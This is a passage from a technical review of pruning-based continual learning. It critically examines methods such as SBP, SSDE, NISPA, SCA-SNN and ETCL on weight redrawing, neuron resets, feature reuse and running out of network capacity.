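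Redrawing weights at random can do harm when all classes share one set of outputs. The class-incremental version of NISPA omits this step because random weights would change the scores of classes that the network hasn't learned yet. For example, if the correct class has a score of 3 and a redrawn neuron gives an untrained class a score of 5, the network will choose the untrained class.

### Selective Backpropagation

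*Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Khan, Al-Atrash and Ayub, 2026) presents SBP, a method that redraws free weights much more often and doesn't cut any connections. SBP is for few-shot class-incremental learning, in which a network first learns many classes from plentiful data and then learns new ones from a handful of images each.

Before each training session, SBP assigns a random share of each layer's parameters to that session, without using importance scores. In the main experiments, the first session got 85% and each of the eight later ones about 1.8%. Only the parameters assigned to the current session train. Those from earlier sessions stay frozen, and the free ones get no gradient. An assigned parameter never becomes free again, even if it contributed little to its session.

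SBP does not mask its layers, so the free weights still take part in every calculation. It gives them new random values at the start of every epoch to stop the current session from relying on them. It classifies an image by comparing the image's features with a stored average for each class and picking the nearest. This comparison leaves out the features that belong to unassigned capacity, so SBP does have a kind of mask at its last layer.

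Khan and colleagues tested SBP on CIFAR-100, with 60 classes in the first session and five new classes, with five images each, in every later one. The table compares the full method with two reduced versions and with ordinary fine-tuning, which protects nothing:

| Version | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBP | 82.70% | 78.40% | 57.90% | 68.73% |
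| SBP without redrawing | 82.57% | 1.88% | 1.56% | 10.62% |
| All weights trainable, stored class averages | 84.10% | 13.90% | 4.30% | 15.46% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.42% | 51.40% | 1.00% | 19.86% |

When the free weights were not redrawn, accuracy after session 2 was close to the 1.54% expected from guessing among 65 classes. Khan and colleagues conclude that what the network learned in session 1 depended on the fixed random values of the free weights, so changing those values destroyed it.

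That explains the direction of the result, but the collapse is surprisingly large. Session 2 should have changed only about 1.8% of each layer's parameters, over 40 small training steps, yet it did more damage than training every weight. Some of this comes from the stored class averages, which become useless when the features change, but the version that trained every weight also used them and kept 13.90%. If the version without redrawing still gave some free weights new values between sessions, that sudden change could have caused much of the collapse.

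The result is also weak evidence of how useful it is to reserve weights for later. When Khan and colleagues varied the first session's share of the weights, 50% gave an average accuracy of 62.54%, 95% gave 69.60% and 99% gave 69.03%. On CIFAR-100, where the new classes resemble the old ones, most of the accuracy seems to come from good features learned in the first session.

SBP's random assignment is fast. The CIFAR-100 run took 14 minutes, compared with 11 for ordinary fine-tuning and 20 for WaRP, the next fastest of the specialised methods that Khan and colleagues tested.

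### The 80-session run

To test a longer sequence, Khan and colleagues trained a network on 600 ImageNet classes and then added the other 400 in 80 sessions, again with five images per class. They assigned 90% of the network to the first session, which left about 0.125% for each later one.

| Method | Before the 80 sessions | After 30 | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBP | 72.45% | 50.96% | 39.08% |
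| WaRP | 63.20% | 51.40% | 12.90% |
| OrCo | 27.00% | 23.20% | 18.40% |
| ADBS | 61.50% | 22.20% | 14.50% |

WaRP was slightly ahead of SBP after 30 sessions but then collapsed, while SBP declined much more gradually. A test that stopped at 30 sessions would have ranked WaRP first. With a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network, SBP ended at 45.07%.

SBP's final score of 39.08% is less impressive than its lead, though. A network that stopped learning after the first session and never recognised any of the 400 new classes would have scored 72.45% on the 600 old ones, which is 43.5% over all 1,000. SBP's gains on new classes therefore didn't make up for its losses on old ones. On CIFAR-100 it does beat this baseline, with 57.90% against 49.6%. It also learned new classes from a different dataset, and ended 2.45 points ahead of WaRP after a switch from everyday objects to birds.

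### Testing the zero-mean argument

Khan and colleagues argue that redrawing the free weights makes them harmless. The random values average zero, so their expected contribution is also zero, and training has to find a solution that does not vary with them.

A network with one output shows which part of this is right. Let the input be 1 and the correct output 5, and let the output be the sum of a trainable weight $w$ and a free weight $f$. If $f$ stays fixed at 2, training moves $w$ to 3. When a later session changes $f$ to −1, the output drops to 2. If $f$ is instead random with a mean of zero, the average squared error is

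$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w+f-5)^2\big]=(w-5)^2+\text{Var}(f)$$

The best value of $w$ is now 5, so redrawing prevents $w$ from compensating for one particular value of $f$. But when the later session sets $f$ to −1, the output is 4, which is still wrong. The noise adds a constant to the error whatever $w$ is, so training can't make the output independent of $f$. Only cutting or masking the connection can do that.

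In a deeper network, training can reduce the effect of the noise, for example by making useful signals large relative to it. This makes the network somewhat robust to random changes, but the weights that a later session trains aren't random. Suppose 100 free weights each contribute 0.1 to a neuron's sum. If the signs of the contributions are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. If training gives them all the same sign for some image, the total is 10, which is far larger than the changes the network has been trained to handle.

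The free weights' average effect is also no longer zero after a ReLU. If the rest of a neuron's sum is 0 and the free weights add 1 or −1 with equal probability, the neuron outputs 1 or 0, an average of 0.5. The layers above can learn to rely on that average, which changes when the free weights change. SBP also redraws the free weights only once per epoch, so the assigned weights can adapt to each draw. In the first session, the falling learning rate limits this adaptation near the end of training.

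Khan and colleagues support their argument with plots of five old classes, whose features stay in separate clusters after session 2. One later session is too short to test for a problem that builds up over many. Accuracy declines slowly in the 80-session run, as it would if small amounts of interference accumulated, although the growing number of classes also lowers accuracy. The ablation only compares redrawing the free weights with leaving them at fixed random values. A more direct test would compare redrawing with holding the free weights at zero, and with cutting their connections to neurons that earlier sessions use.

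### Resetting neurons during a task

Neurons, including newly reinitialised ones, can also go silent while the network is still training on a task. Continual backpropagation, which *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) studies, therefore replaces a few low-utility neurons throughout training. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a version that estimates a neuron's utility from how much its activation varies and how large its outgoing weights are. Each replaced neuron gets random incoming weights, zero outgoing weights and a cleared optimiser state.

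The new neuron's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't change the network's output at first. It can still learn, because it produces a nonzero output for some inputs, which gives its outgoing weights a gradient. Once those weights move away from zero, its incoming weights can learn too. But continual backpropagation doesn't protect old tasks, so a pruning method could use it on free neurons only.

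*Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines resets with frozen weights. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper's method, SSDE, assigns each task a sub-network before training, based on a written description of the task, and freezes that sub-network's weights after training. As tasks accumulate, frozen weights make up more of each new sub-network, so the few trainable neurons matter more.

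ReDo, an earlier method by Sokar and colleagues, resets dormant neurons, meaning those whose average activation is very low compared with the rest of their layer. Zheng and colleagues instead measure how much a neuron reacts to a small change $\Delta$ in the input $s$:

$$c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_i(s)-h_i(s+\Delta)\big|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}\,\big|h_j(s)-h_j(s+\Delta)\big|}$$

The sum runs over the $n$ neurons of the task's sub-network in that layer. A neuron has a score of 1 if its output changes by the average amount, and a score of 0 if its output is constant. Suppose the outputs of five neurons change by 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The average is 0.04, so the scores are 2.5, 1.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.6, the method resets the last three neurons.

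Zheng and colleagues chose this score after studying a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a stick and use it to pull a cup to a target. One failed policy brought the stick to the cup but didn't pull the cup to the target. Its output barely changed when they altered the target's position.

Every 80,000 steps, about 12 times per task, SSDE returns the trainable weights of dormant neurons to the values they had before any training. The frozen weights don't change. On a sequence of ten robot-arm tasks, the average success rates were:

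| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reset by sensitivity, threshold 0.6 | 95% |
| Reset by sensitivity, threshold 0.2 | 86% |
| Reset by sensitivity, threshold 0.8 | 83% |
| Reset by ReDo's activation score | 88% |
| No reset | 85% |

Resetting raised the success rate by ten points with the best threshold but made little difference with the other two. Because the gain depends on the threshold, the seven-point lead over ReDo's score is also hard to interpret. If Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold only for their own score, a better threshold for ReDo might have closed some of the gap.

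Other evidence on resets is mixed. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that the share of dormant neurons stayed nearly constant with continual backpropagation over 400 million steps of simulated robot control, but rose steadily with an ordinary optimiser. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), however, ReDo had the second-highest share of dormant neurons among eight approaches after a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, and only the baseline had a higher share.

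In a method that relies on pruning, these resets can also leave fewer neurons for later tasks. SSDE fixes the size of each sub-network in advance, so reactivating a silent neuron inside one takes nothing from later tasks. But in AGS-CL, later tasks use the silent neurons, and a reset in the middle of training would make the current task more likely to use them up.

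## Choosing how far the next task may reuse earlier features

The newly reinitialised weights include the reuse connections, which let the next task use features learned on earlier tasks. The algorithm can keep all of these connections, keep some of them, or remove them all so that every task has its own separate part of the network. None of these options harms earlier tasks. Reusing features saves neurons, but it makes the new task depend on features that may not suit it.

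### What sharing saves and what it costs

In the running example, layers A and B each have four active neurons after task 1 and six free ones. Suppose task 2 would need four new neurons per layer if it had to learn everything itself, but only two if it could read all of task 1's features. As a compromise, it could read two of task 1's neurons in each layer and add three of its own. These needs are invented, but the other figures follow from them:

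| | No reuse | Reuse of two old neurons per layer | Reuse of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights from A to B | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| New neurons per layer | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Free neurons per layer left for task 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weights from A to B needed to run task 2 | 16 | 23 | 28 |
| Weights from A to B needed to run both tasks | 32 | 31 | 28 |

Full reuse leaves twice as many neurons for task 3 as isolation does, but running task 2 alone takes more computation because the network must compute task 1's features first. Reading only some old neurons saves less computation than one might expect, because an old neuron in B needs all of its inputs. All four of task 1's neurons in A therefore have to run even if task 2's new neurons read only two of them.

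The effect of reuse on accuracy depends on whether the old features are useful for the new task. Training can push the weights from unhelpful neurons towards zero, but if the new task has few examples, training may instead use those neurons to fit noise. Isolating the new task avoids this risk, but the network then has to learn even the most basic features again from that task's examples.

The sparsity penalty also affects how much a task reuses earlier features. With an L1 penalty, each new neuron may keep connections only from the old neurons that help it. With a group penalty, a new neuron that survives pruning keeps all its connections from old neurons, though some may be very weak.

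### Why old tasks do not improve

Reuse connections carry features only from old neurons to new ones. The proof that later training can't worsen task 1's answers also shows that it can't improve them.

Suppose task 1 is to name birds and task 2 is to name cars, and a new neuron in layer B learns to detect red paint. That neuron might help task 1 recognise a cardinal, but the algorithm has cut its connection to task 1's head. Restoring a useful connection would require learning its weight from task 1's images, which are no longer available. A later bird task could use the red detector straight away.

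Improving old tasks therefore requires loosening the protection somewhere. Aldaajani and colleagues argue that a hard separation between preserved and trainable weights limits how much tasks can share. Their method, SPARS, generally keeps tasks apart but penalises changes to important weights instead of forbidding them, so an old task can improve but can also get worse.

### Reuse layer by layer

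Golkar and colleagues measured reuse by counting how many new filters each task added. If a task adds none in some layer, the existing filters there must have been good enough for it. They trained a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then on tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, until it ran out of capacity after ten tasks in total.

| Hidden layer | Filters | Tasks that added filters |
|---|---|---|
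| 1 | 128 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 512 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 1,024 | All ten |
| 5 | 2,048 | All ten |

Reuse could not appear in the fifth layer, because this network had one shared head and each task used only its own neurons in the last hidden layer. The pattern in the other four layers fits earlier findings that the lower layers of image networks learn general features, such as edges, while higher layers specialise. Golkar and colleagues conclude that a network for continual learning should be wider in its higher layers. Their procedure produces this division without anyone choosing which layers to share, because every new neuron can take input from every old one and the sparsity penalty removes what the task doesn't need.

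The counts are indirect evidence, though. New filters add to the penalty and frozen ones don't, so training favours old filters even where new ones would do slightly better. Golkar and colleagues didn't train a version without reuse connections, which would have shown how much sharing improved accuracy or saved capacity. The tasks also all used small photographs of everyday things, which makes sharing easy.

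Golkar and colleagues' results on permuted MNIST are harder to interpret. After ten tasks, the first hidden layer was 18% full and the second was 40% full. They attribute the difference to reuse of first-layer features, since the shared head ruled out reuse in the second layer. But each task shuffles the pixels differently, so a neuron that detected a vertical stroke in task 1 sums scattered, unrelated pixels in task 2. The second layer can probably still learn from these arbitrary sums if there are enough of them, so low neuron counts don't prove that the tasks have anything in common.

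Old features are rarely enough on their own. Golkar and colleagues' small convolutional network ran out of free neurons after four tasks. From then on, they could only train new heads on top of the frozen features, and accuracy on later tasks fell sharply.

### Comparing reuse with an evenly split network

Gurbuz and Dovrolis compared their method, NISPA, with complete isolation, in which they divided the network's connections equally among the tasks and trained each share separately. On 20 CIFAR-100 tasks of five classes each, the isolated parts scored below 50%, compared with 20% for guessing. NISPA averaged about 76%, and on most tasks it matched a network that used all its connections for that task alone. Gurbuz and Dovrolis conclude that NISPA's success depends on new neurons using old features as well as on protecting old tasks.

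The comparison probably exaggerates the value of reuse, because the isolated networks had very few connections. NISPA used 10% of the possible connections, so a network with a twentieth of those has only 0.5%. If they are scattered at random, a filter that could take input from 64 filters in the layer below has a 73% chance ($0.995^{64}$) of having no input. Isolated blocks of whole filters would waste fewer connections, but each block would have only about three of the 64 filters in each of the first two layers.

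An equal split also ignores differences between tasks. NISPA sets the number of neurons for each task based on activations, which could have raised its accuracy even without reuse.

On the sequence of digits, letters and clothing, NISPA nearly matched the single-task networks on the first four tasks but did rather poorly on the clothing. Gurbuz and Dovrolis say this is because features learned from handwriting don't help to recognise clothes. That is plausible, but the clothing task also came last, when the fewest free neurons were left. Training on it first would have distinguished between the two explanations.

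### Growing new paths or reuse connections

Whenever NISPA cuts a connection into an active neuron, it grows a new one into a free neuron. A new connection that starts at an active neuron reuses earlier features, while one that starts at a free neuron helps build a path independent of earlier tasks. NISPA picks the starting neuron at random, so the share of reuse connections roughly follows the share of active neurons in the layer below. Early tasks therefore mostly get new paths, and later tasks rely increasingly on old features, whether or not the tasks are related.

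To test how task similarity affects reuse, Gurbuz and Dovrolis trained a network on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with some of the pixels shuffled. The more pixels they shuffled, the more new neurons the second task used. They found no consistent pattern in which layers gained new neurons, whereas Golkar and colleagues did find one with photographs. Shuffling pixels disturbs even the simplest features, so there is no reason to expect the lowest layer to be the most reusable here.

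They then compared three rules for growing connections on two sequences of five tasks. In one sequence, each task shuffled only 10% of the pixels, so the tasks were alike. In the other, each task shuffled all of them. The average accuracies were:

| New connections | 10% of pixels shuffled | All pixels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| New paths only | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Random mix | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Reuse connections only | 97.3% | 97.0% |

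The largest gap in accuracy is 0.3 points, or 30 of the 10,000 test images. Gurbuz and Dovrolis don't report how much results varied between runs of this experiment, so the gap may be partly noise. They chose a large network, with 2,000 neurons in each of two hidden layers, so that all three rules would reach similar accuracy without running short of neurons. They needed this to compare how many neurons each rule used.

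The main result is therefore the neuron counts. On similar tasks, growing only reuse connections kept the number of new active neurons low. Growing only new paths used up neurons quickly without improving accuracy. On unrelated tasks, relying on reuse connections gave the lowest accuracy, by a small margin. Gurbuz and Dovrolis recommend the random mix when nothing is known about how similar the tasks will be.

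Even the rule that grew only new paths allowed some reuse, because a free neuron's existing connections to other free neurons turn into reuse connections when it becomes active. The trial therefore compares more reuse with less, and doesn't show what happens without any.

The large amount of training data probably also kept the differences small. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that earlier knowledge helps most when the new task has little data, because with plenty of data a model can reach its best performance without it. Each of these digit tasks had tens of thousands of training images. A trial with a few dozen images per task would better test whether reuse improves accuracy.

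### How similarity affects reuse

An experiment with a small network explains why similar tasks can still interfere with each other. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a network with two hidden neurons to imitate two fixed networks in turn, each with one hidden neuron. They could set the overlap $V$ between the two fixed networks' weights anywhere from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The trained network had a separate head for each task.

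After the first task, one neuron had copied the first network and the other was almost idle. With ordinary training and no protection, what happened next depended on the overlap:

- When the tasks were nearly identical, training kept using the first neuron, which barely had to change.
- When they were unrelated, training woke the idle neuron and left the first one almost alone.
- When they were somewhat similar, training changed both neurons, and the network forgot the first task most.

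Lee and colleagues name this pattern after the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail. As the tasks become more similar, training is more likely to alter the old neuron, but each alteration does less harm. The total damage is greatest at intermediate similarity, where training alters the neuron a good deal and the alterations still do harm.

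A simplified case shows what freezing changes. Suppose the neurons are linear (they pass on their sum unchanged), their weight vectors $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ have length 1, and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If training turns the first neuron from $\mathbf{w}_1$ all the way to $\mathbf{w}_2$, the mean squared error on task 1 becomes

$$\|\mathbf{w}_1-\mathbf{w}_2\|^2=2-2V$$

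If the neuron is frozen instead, that error is zero at every $V$. Task 2 can still read the neuron through its own head, and the best it can do with that neuron alone leaves an error of

$$1-V^2$$

The frozen neuron leaves only 19% of task 2 unexplained when the overlap is 0.9, but 75% when it is 0.5, so at the lower overlap new neurons must learn most of the task. An old feature has to match the new task closely before it can replace a new one. In a wide network, however, many partly suitable features can combine to cover what no single one does.

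Lee and colleagues found the same tendency with real images, using pairs of two-class clothing tasks and varying how similar the tasks were by blending their data. The network relied mainly on one or two hidden neurons for the first task, and it relied on those neurons more for the second task when the two tasks were more similar.

They also tried protecting the first task with elastic weight consolidation and with replay. A very strong penalty on changing the old weights, which they compare to freezing a neuron, made learning nearly independent of how similar the tasks were. Replay was far better than the penalty for nearly identical or unrelated tasks, and let the first task keep improving. For somewhat similar tasks, replay did worse than the penalty, and also worse than reinitialising the whole network and then training on both tasks. A partly suitable starting point can evidently be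 worse than a random one, which is another reason to reinitialise free neurons before the next task.

*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that related tasks can help each other, while dissimilar tasks interfere when they share representations. A mathematical analysis in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) finds that freezing most weights and training a few works better than updating all of them when the tasks' ideal weights are close together. Pruning methods already protect old tasks from interference by cutting connections, so task similarity affects only how much the new task gains from reusing old features.

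### Selecting old neurons by similarity

If the gain depends on similarity, an algorithm could measure similarity and then decide how much to share. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Similarity-based Context Aware Continual Learning for Spiking Neural Networks* with a method called SCA-SNN. Its neurons send discrete pulses instead of continuous values, but its rules for sharing don't depend on that. Unlike the pruning loop, SCA-SNN adds neurons to the network for each task.

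Before training, the algorithm passes the new task's images through the neurons of each old task and compares the resulting features with stored averages. This gives a distance between 0 and 1 for each old task, with small values for similar ones. If $A$ is the smallest distance and $M$ the largest number of neurons a layer may gain, the new task receives

$$M\left(1-e^{-\alpha A}\right)$$

new neurons in that layer. With $\alpha=5$, which gave the best results, a task at distance 0.12 gets 45% of the maximum and one at distance 0.74 gets 98%. In a network of fixed size, the same formula could set the share of free neurons to reinitialise for each task, which Jung and colleagues keep constant.

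The new neurons start out connected to all the old ones. During training, the algorithm keeps the old neurons' incoming weights fixed but still computes their gradients. Han and colleagues reason that a large gradient means the old neuron would have to change a lot to suit the new task, so it is probably unhelpful as it is. The algorithm disconnects old neurons whose gradients stay large, and sets a stricter limit for neurons from less similar tasks.

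On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, task 7 was at distance 0.12 from task 3 and 0.74 from task 6. When learning task 7, the network dropped 18.57% of task 3's neurons and 45.46% of task 6's. This shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it is weak evidence that task 3's neurons were more useful for task 7, because the distance itself helps to set the limit.

The gradient rule can also give the wrong answer about which old neurons are useful, because the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights (see the formula in the previous section). An old neuron that the new task does not use has outgoing weights near zero and so a small gradient, which the rule counts as evidence that the neuron is useful. A neuron that the new task uses heavily can have a large gradient. The timing makes this worse, because the rule multiplies each epoch's evidence by $e^{-\text{epoch}/2}$,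 which is below 1% by the tenth epoch. The algorithm therefore makes most of its decisions while the new neurons' weights are still close to random.

Selecting which old neurons to reuse mainly reduced computation. When Han and colleagues varied how readily the algorithm dropped old neurons, accuracy stayed at about 85%. Each task used 8.4 million connections on average, compared with 11.2 million in a standard network of the same design, and the estimated energy for one pass through the network fell from 4.0 to 3.3 millijoules.

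Similarity can also determine whether tasks share a network at all. *TSN-Affinity* (Żurek, Faber and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded games or robot movements. A mask selects individual weights for each task. The mask for a new task can select only unused weights unless reuse is switched on, in which case it can also select weights used by earlier tasks, which stay frozen.

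For each new task, the algorithm runs every old task's sub-network on the new recordings and measures how well the sub-network's actions match the recorded ones. It can also compare the networks' internal features. If the closest old task is within a set threshold, the new task joins that task's copy of the network. Otherwise it gets a fresh copy. A stricter threshold creates more copies, with fewer tasks sharing each one.

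Żurek and colleagues report that this improved overall performance, mostly on Atari games and less on simulated robot-arm tasks, which differed more from each other. The extra copies add weights as well as separating unlike tasks, so part of any improvement over a single network may come from the added weights.

### Transfer in both directions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, present ETCL, which tries to help both new and old tasks. It gives each task a mask over individual weights, as Winning SubNetworks does. The mask may include old weights, which stay frozen in the hidden layers. When ETCL finds that an earlier task resembles the new one, it does two more things:

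1. At the start of training, it nudges the new task's mask towards weights that suit the most similar old task's sub-network. It does this once, by adding that sub-network's gradient to the new task's own.
2. During training, it pulls the new head's weights towards those of similar old tasks, and also updates the old tasks' head weights.

The second step is the part that can improve old tasks. To limit the harm, ETCL changes the old heads only in directions that the old tasks' features hardly use. This also limits the improvement, because a change that never touches the old features can't alter the old answers. Any improvement has to come from the small overlap that the method allows.

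Wang and colleagues tested ETCL on sequences of similar tasks, such as judging whether a different celebrity is smiling in each task, and on sequences that mixed similar and dissimilar tasks. In the table, forward transfer is the accuracy on new tasks minus that of a separate network trained on each task. SupSup is an earlier method that chooses a mask for each task over random weights that never train, so it has no learned features to share. All figures are average percentage points:

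| Method | Similar tasks: forward | Similar tasks: backward | Mixed tasks: forward | Mixed tasks: backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupSup | −3.5 | 0 | −3.6 | 0 |
| Winning SubNetworks | +2.8 | 0 | −2.9 | 0 |
| ETCL | +10.6 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

Winning SubNetworks lets a task reuse any old weight without checking similarity. This helped when all the tasks were alike, but the method did worse than separate networks on the mixed sequences. SupSup fell even further behind without reusing any learned features, so the simpler explanation is that each task had less of the network to itself, rather than that the old features were unhelpful.

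ETCL's backward transfer raises accuracy on old tasks by about one point. This is too little to explain why removing the second step reduced average accuracy by 9 to 12.5 points on the four sequences of similar tasks. Most of that step's benefit probably comes from pulling the new head towards the old ones. This suits the celebrity tasks, in which the model answers the same question about different faces, but it would help much less if the new task had different labels. Removing the first step reduced accuracy by 0.4 to 3 points.

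ETCL treats two tasks as similar if the distance between them is smaller in the trained network than in an untrained copy by more than a threshold. The published formula divides each distance by the total distance to all old tasks. With only one old task, the result is always 1 in both networks, so the second task could never count as similar to the first. Wang and colleagues set the threshold separately for each task sequence, from 0.50 to 0.95.

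### Distillation between sub-networks

A network can learn to imitate old neurons instead of reading them directly. This is called distillation, and the imitated network is called the teacher. Xue, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation-Guided Structural Transfer for Continual Learning Beyond Sparse Distributed Memory*, use distillation in a network where only the few most active neurons in a layer respond to each input. Different tasks then tend to use different neurons, which reduces interference but also means that tasks share little.

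SSD keeps a copy of the network from the end of the previous task as the teacher and finds the neurons that were active most often in that copy. While training on the new task's images, it encourages the new network to match the teacher's activations on those neurons and the teacher's final outputs. It needs no stored images from old tasks.

With ten active neurons out of 10,000, SSD raised accuracy on five CIFAR-10 tasks from 71% to 81% in class-incremental testing. Average backward transfer improved from −18.3 to −12.3 points, but the network still forgot a good deal because distillation discourages changes to old features without preventing them.

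The experiments give little evidence that choosing particular neurons matters. Distilling only the most active neurons gave 80.83% accuracy, against 80.56% for distilling all of them. Accuracy was highest, at 81.74%, when matching the hidden neurons received a tenth of the weight and matching the outputs received the rest. Most of SSD's gain therefore seems to come from preserving the old network's outputs. Xue and colleagues did not measure whether old features helped the network learn new tasks faster or better.

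## Tracking free capacity and acting when it runs out

Tasks use up a network more slowly when they reuse old features, but most still take some free neurons, and the pruning loop never releases them. Counting the free neurons left in each layer after each task shows which layer will fill first while there is still time to act.

### What to count after each task

The most useful number to track is how many free neurons each layer has left. The next most useful are the counts of frozen, cut and free weights between each pair of layers, because they show how many weights the next task can train.

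In the running example, task 1 left four active neurons in each of layers A and B. Suppose task 2 needs three new neurons in the upper layer, B, but only one in the lower layer, A, because task 1's simple features also suit task 2.

| | After task 1 | After task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free neurons in A | 6 | 5 |
| Free neurons in B | 6 | 3 |
| Frozen weights from A to B | 16 | 31 |
| Cut weights | 24 | 39 |
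| Free weights | 60 | 30 |

Each of the three new neurons in B has ten incoming weights. The algorithm freezes the five from active neurons in A and cuts the five from free neurons. Task 2 therefore took only four of the 12 free neurons but half of the free weights. Cutting has also used up 39 weights, more than the 31 that hold the knowledge it protects.

In general, let $n$ be the number of neurons in A, $a_s$ the number active after task $s$, and $b_s$ the number that task $s$ adds to B. Then

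$$\text{frozen}=\sum_s a_s b_s\qquad\qquad \text{cut}=\sum_s (n-a_s)\,b_s$$

In the example, 4 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 31 weights are frozen. Multiplying the numbers of active neurons in the two layers gives 5 × 7 = 35, which wrongly includes the four weights from task 2's neuron in A to task 1's neurons in B that were already cut.

It also helps to track how much each task reuses from earlier ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018) presents HAT, which learns a mask over the neurons for each task along with the weights. Comparing the masks of two tasks gives an estimate of the percentage of the earlier task's weights that the later one reuses, and combining all the masks gives the share of the network in use.

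### What happens when one layer fills up

Suppose layer B fills up while layer A, directly below it, still has five free neurons. Every weight out of those five now leads into an active neuron, so the algorithm has cut them all, and the five neurons can't affect any layer above. In a plain stack of layers, a full layer makes all free neurons below it useless in this way. The layers above it can still learn, but only from its frozen features.

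A full layer does the most harm when it is the last hidden layer. If each task has its own head, only the new head's weights can still be trained, so the network can only recombine features it learned for earlier tasks. If all tasks share one head, the weights from the last hidden layer to the outputs all belong to earlier tasks, so no weights are left to train for a new task.

Running out of capacity in the early layers does less harm than running out in every layer, unless the new task looks very different from the earlier ones. *A continual learning survey* (2019) compared PackNet and HAT on a network that had to learn house-number digits after other tasks. PackNet had no capacity left. HAT had none left in the early layers but could still use the 18.8% left in the later ones. But on sequences whose tasks differed in their low-level features, the shortage in the early layers made learning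 with HAT difficult.

### How long the first networks lasted

Golkar and colleagues' permuted MNIST network had 2,000 neurons in each hidden layer. After ten tasks, it had used 18% of the first layer and 40% of the second. Tasks did not reuse neurons in the second layer, which filled at a steady 4%, or about 80 neurons, per task. At that rate the second layer would be full after 25 tasks, and the network did fit about 25, with accuracy still at 98.4%.

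The neuron counts also show that little of the network held learned features. After ten tasks, at most 7% of the weights between the two layers (0.18 × 0.40) were frozen, even if all the active neurons in the first layer had been there from the start. Cuts had removed at least 33% of these weights.

Networks trained on photographs filled up much faster. The small CIFAR network that ran out of neurons after four tasks had a graceful-forgetting margin of 1%. With a margin of 2%, it lasted until the sixth and last task and kept its accuracy high throughout, so allowing one more point of accuracy loss per task was worth it. The network was also poorly suited to the method because 95% of its weights were in a single layer after the convolutions.

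The wider network, with a shared head, held ten tasks, but free filters ran short before it was full. The first seven tasks each took about 12% of the filters in the last hidden layer, more than 85% in total, which left less than 5% each for the last three. Accuracy on those three was lower than with separate networks or with one network trained on all the tasks together.

### Recognising a full network

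A growing gap between accuracy on each new task and the accuracy of a fresh network trained on that task alone is a sign that capacity is running out. Backward transfer doesn't reveal this, because a full network forgets nothing. In *AdaHAT*, Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026) ran HAT on 20 permuted MNIST tasks in a small network with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 neurons. Backward transfer was nearly perfect at −0.11 points, but HAT's accuracy on each new task averaged 30.5 points below that of a separate network. In a run of 50 tasks, HAT was slightly ahead of the other methods until about the eighth task, when it had almost no free weights left and its average accuracy began to drop sharply.

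*Path-Coordinated Continual Learning with Neural Tangent Kernel-Justified Plasticity* (2025) lists having 80% of parameters frozen as one sign that a network is running out of capacity. A method that cuts connections should count the cut weights toward that 80% too. By that measure, the running example is already at 70% after two tasks.

A network can also be too small to learn all the tasks, whatever the training method. *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the network on all the tasks at once before blaming the continual learning method. If joint training also gives poor accuracy, no method could have done well. A network that passes this test may still be too small for a pruning method, since Ball and colleagues found that PackNet needed up to 3.3 times as many weights as joint training. The test needs the data from every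 task at once, so it's useful for designing an experiment but not for a system already in use.

### Pruning harder

The simplest remedy is to give each task fewer filters. Vahedifar and colleagues limited each task to 3% of the filters, so ten tasks use at most 30%. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy by eight points compared with a budget of 50%.

*TinySubNets* (Pietroń, Faber and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find weights that a task can spare without retraining. After each task, the algorithm picks a layer, prunes slightly more of it and measures the accuracy. It keeps the change if 0.95 × accuracy + 0.05 × sparsity increases, so it accepts a one-point loss of accuracy only if sparsity rises by more than 19 points. Fifty such trials reduced memory use by one to six percentage points and accuracy by less than a point.

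Pruning harder can't help once the network is full, because the tasks already in it have lost their data.

### Widening layers and adding neurons

Golkar and colleagues suggest widening whichever layer is about to run out of free capacity before moving on to the next task. The choice of layer affects how many of the new weights are usable. In the running example, adding four neurons to B brings 40 new weights from A, all of which can be trained on the next task. Adding four neurons to A also brings 40 new weights to B, but 28 of them lead into active neurons and have to be zero, which leaves only 12 usable.

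A network that adds neurons for new tasks may grow faster than the number of tasks. Suppose every task adds 100 neurons to each of two layers and reads all the old ones. After ten tasks, the network has 550,000 frozen weights between the two layers, whereas ten separate networks of the same width would need only 100,000. Growth with full reuse therefore uses fewer weights than separate networks only if reuse greatly reduces the number of neurons each task needs, or if the sparsity penalty removes most of the reuse connections. The parameter count of Progressive Networks, an early growing method, also rose with the square of the number of tasks.

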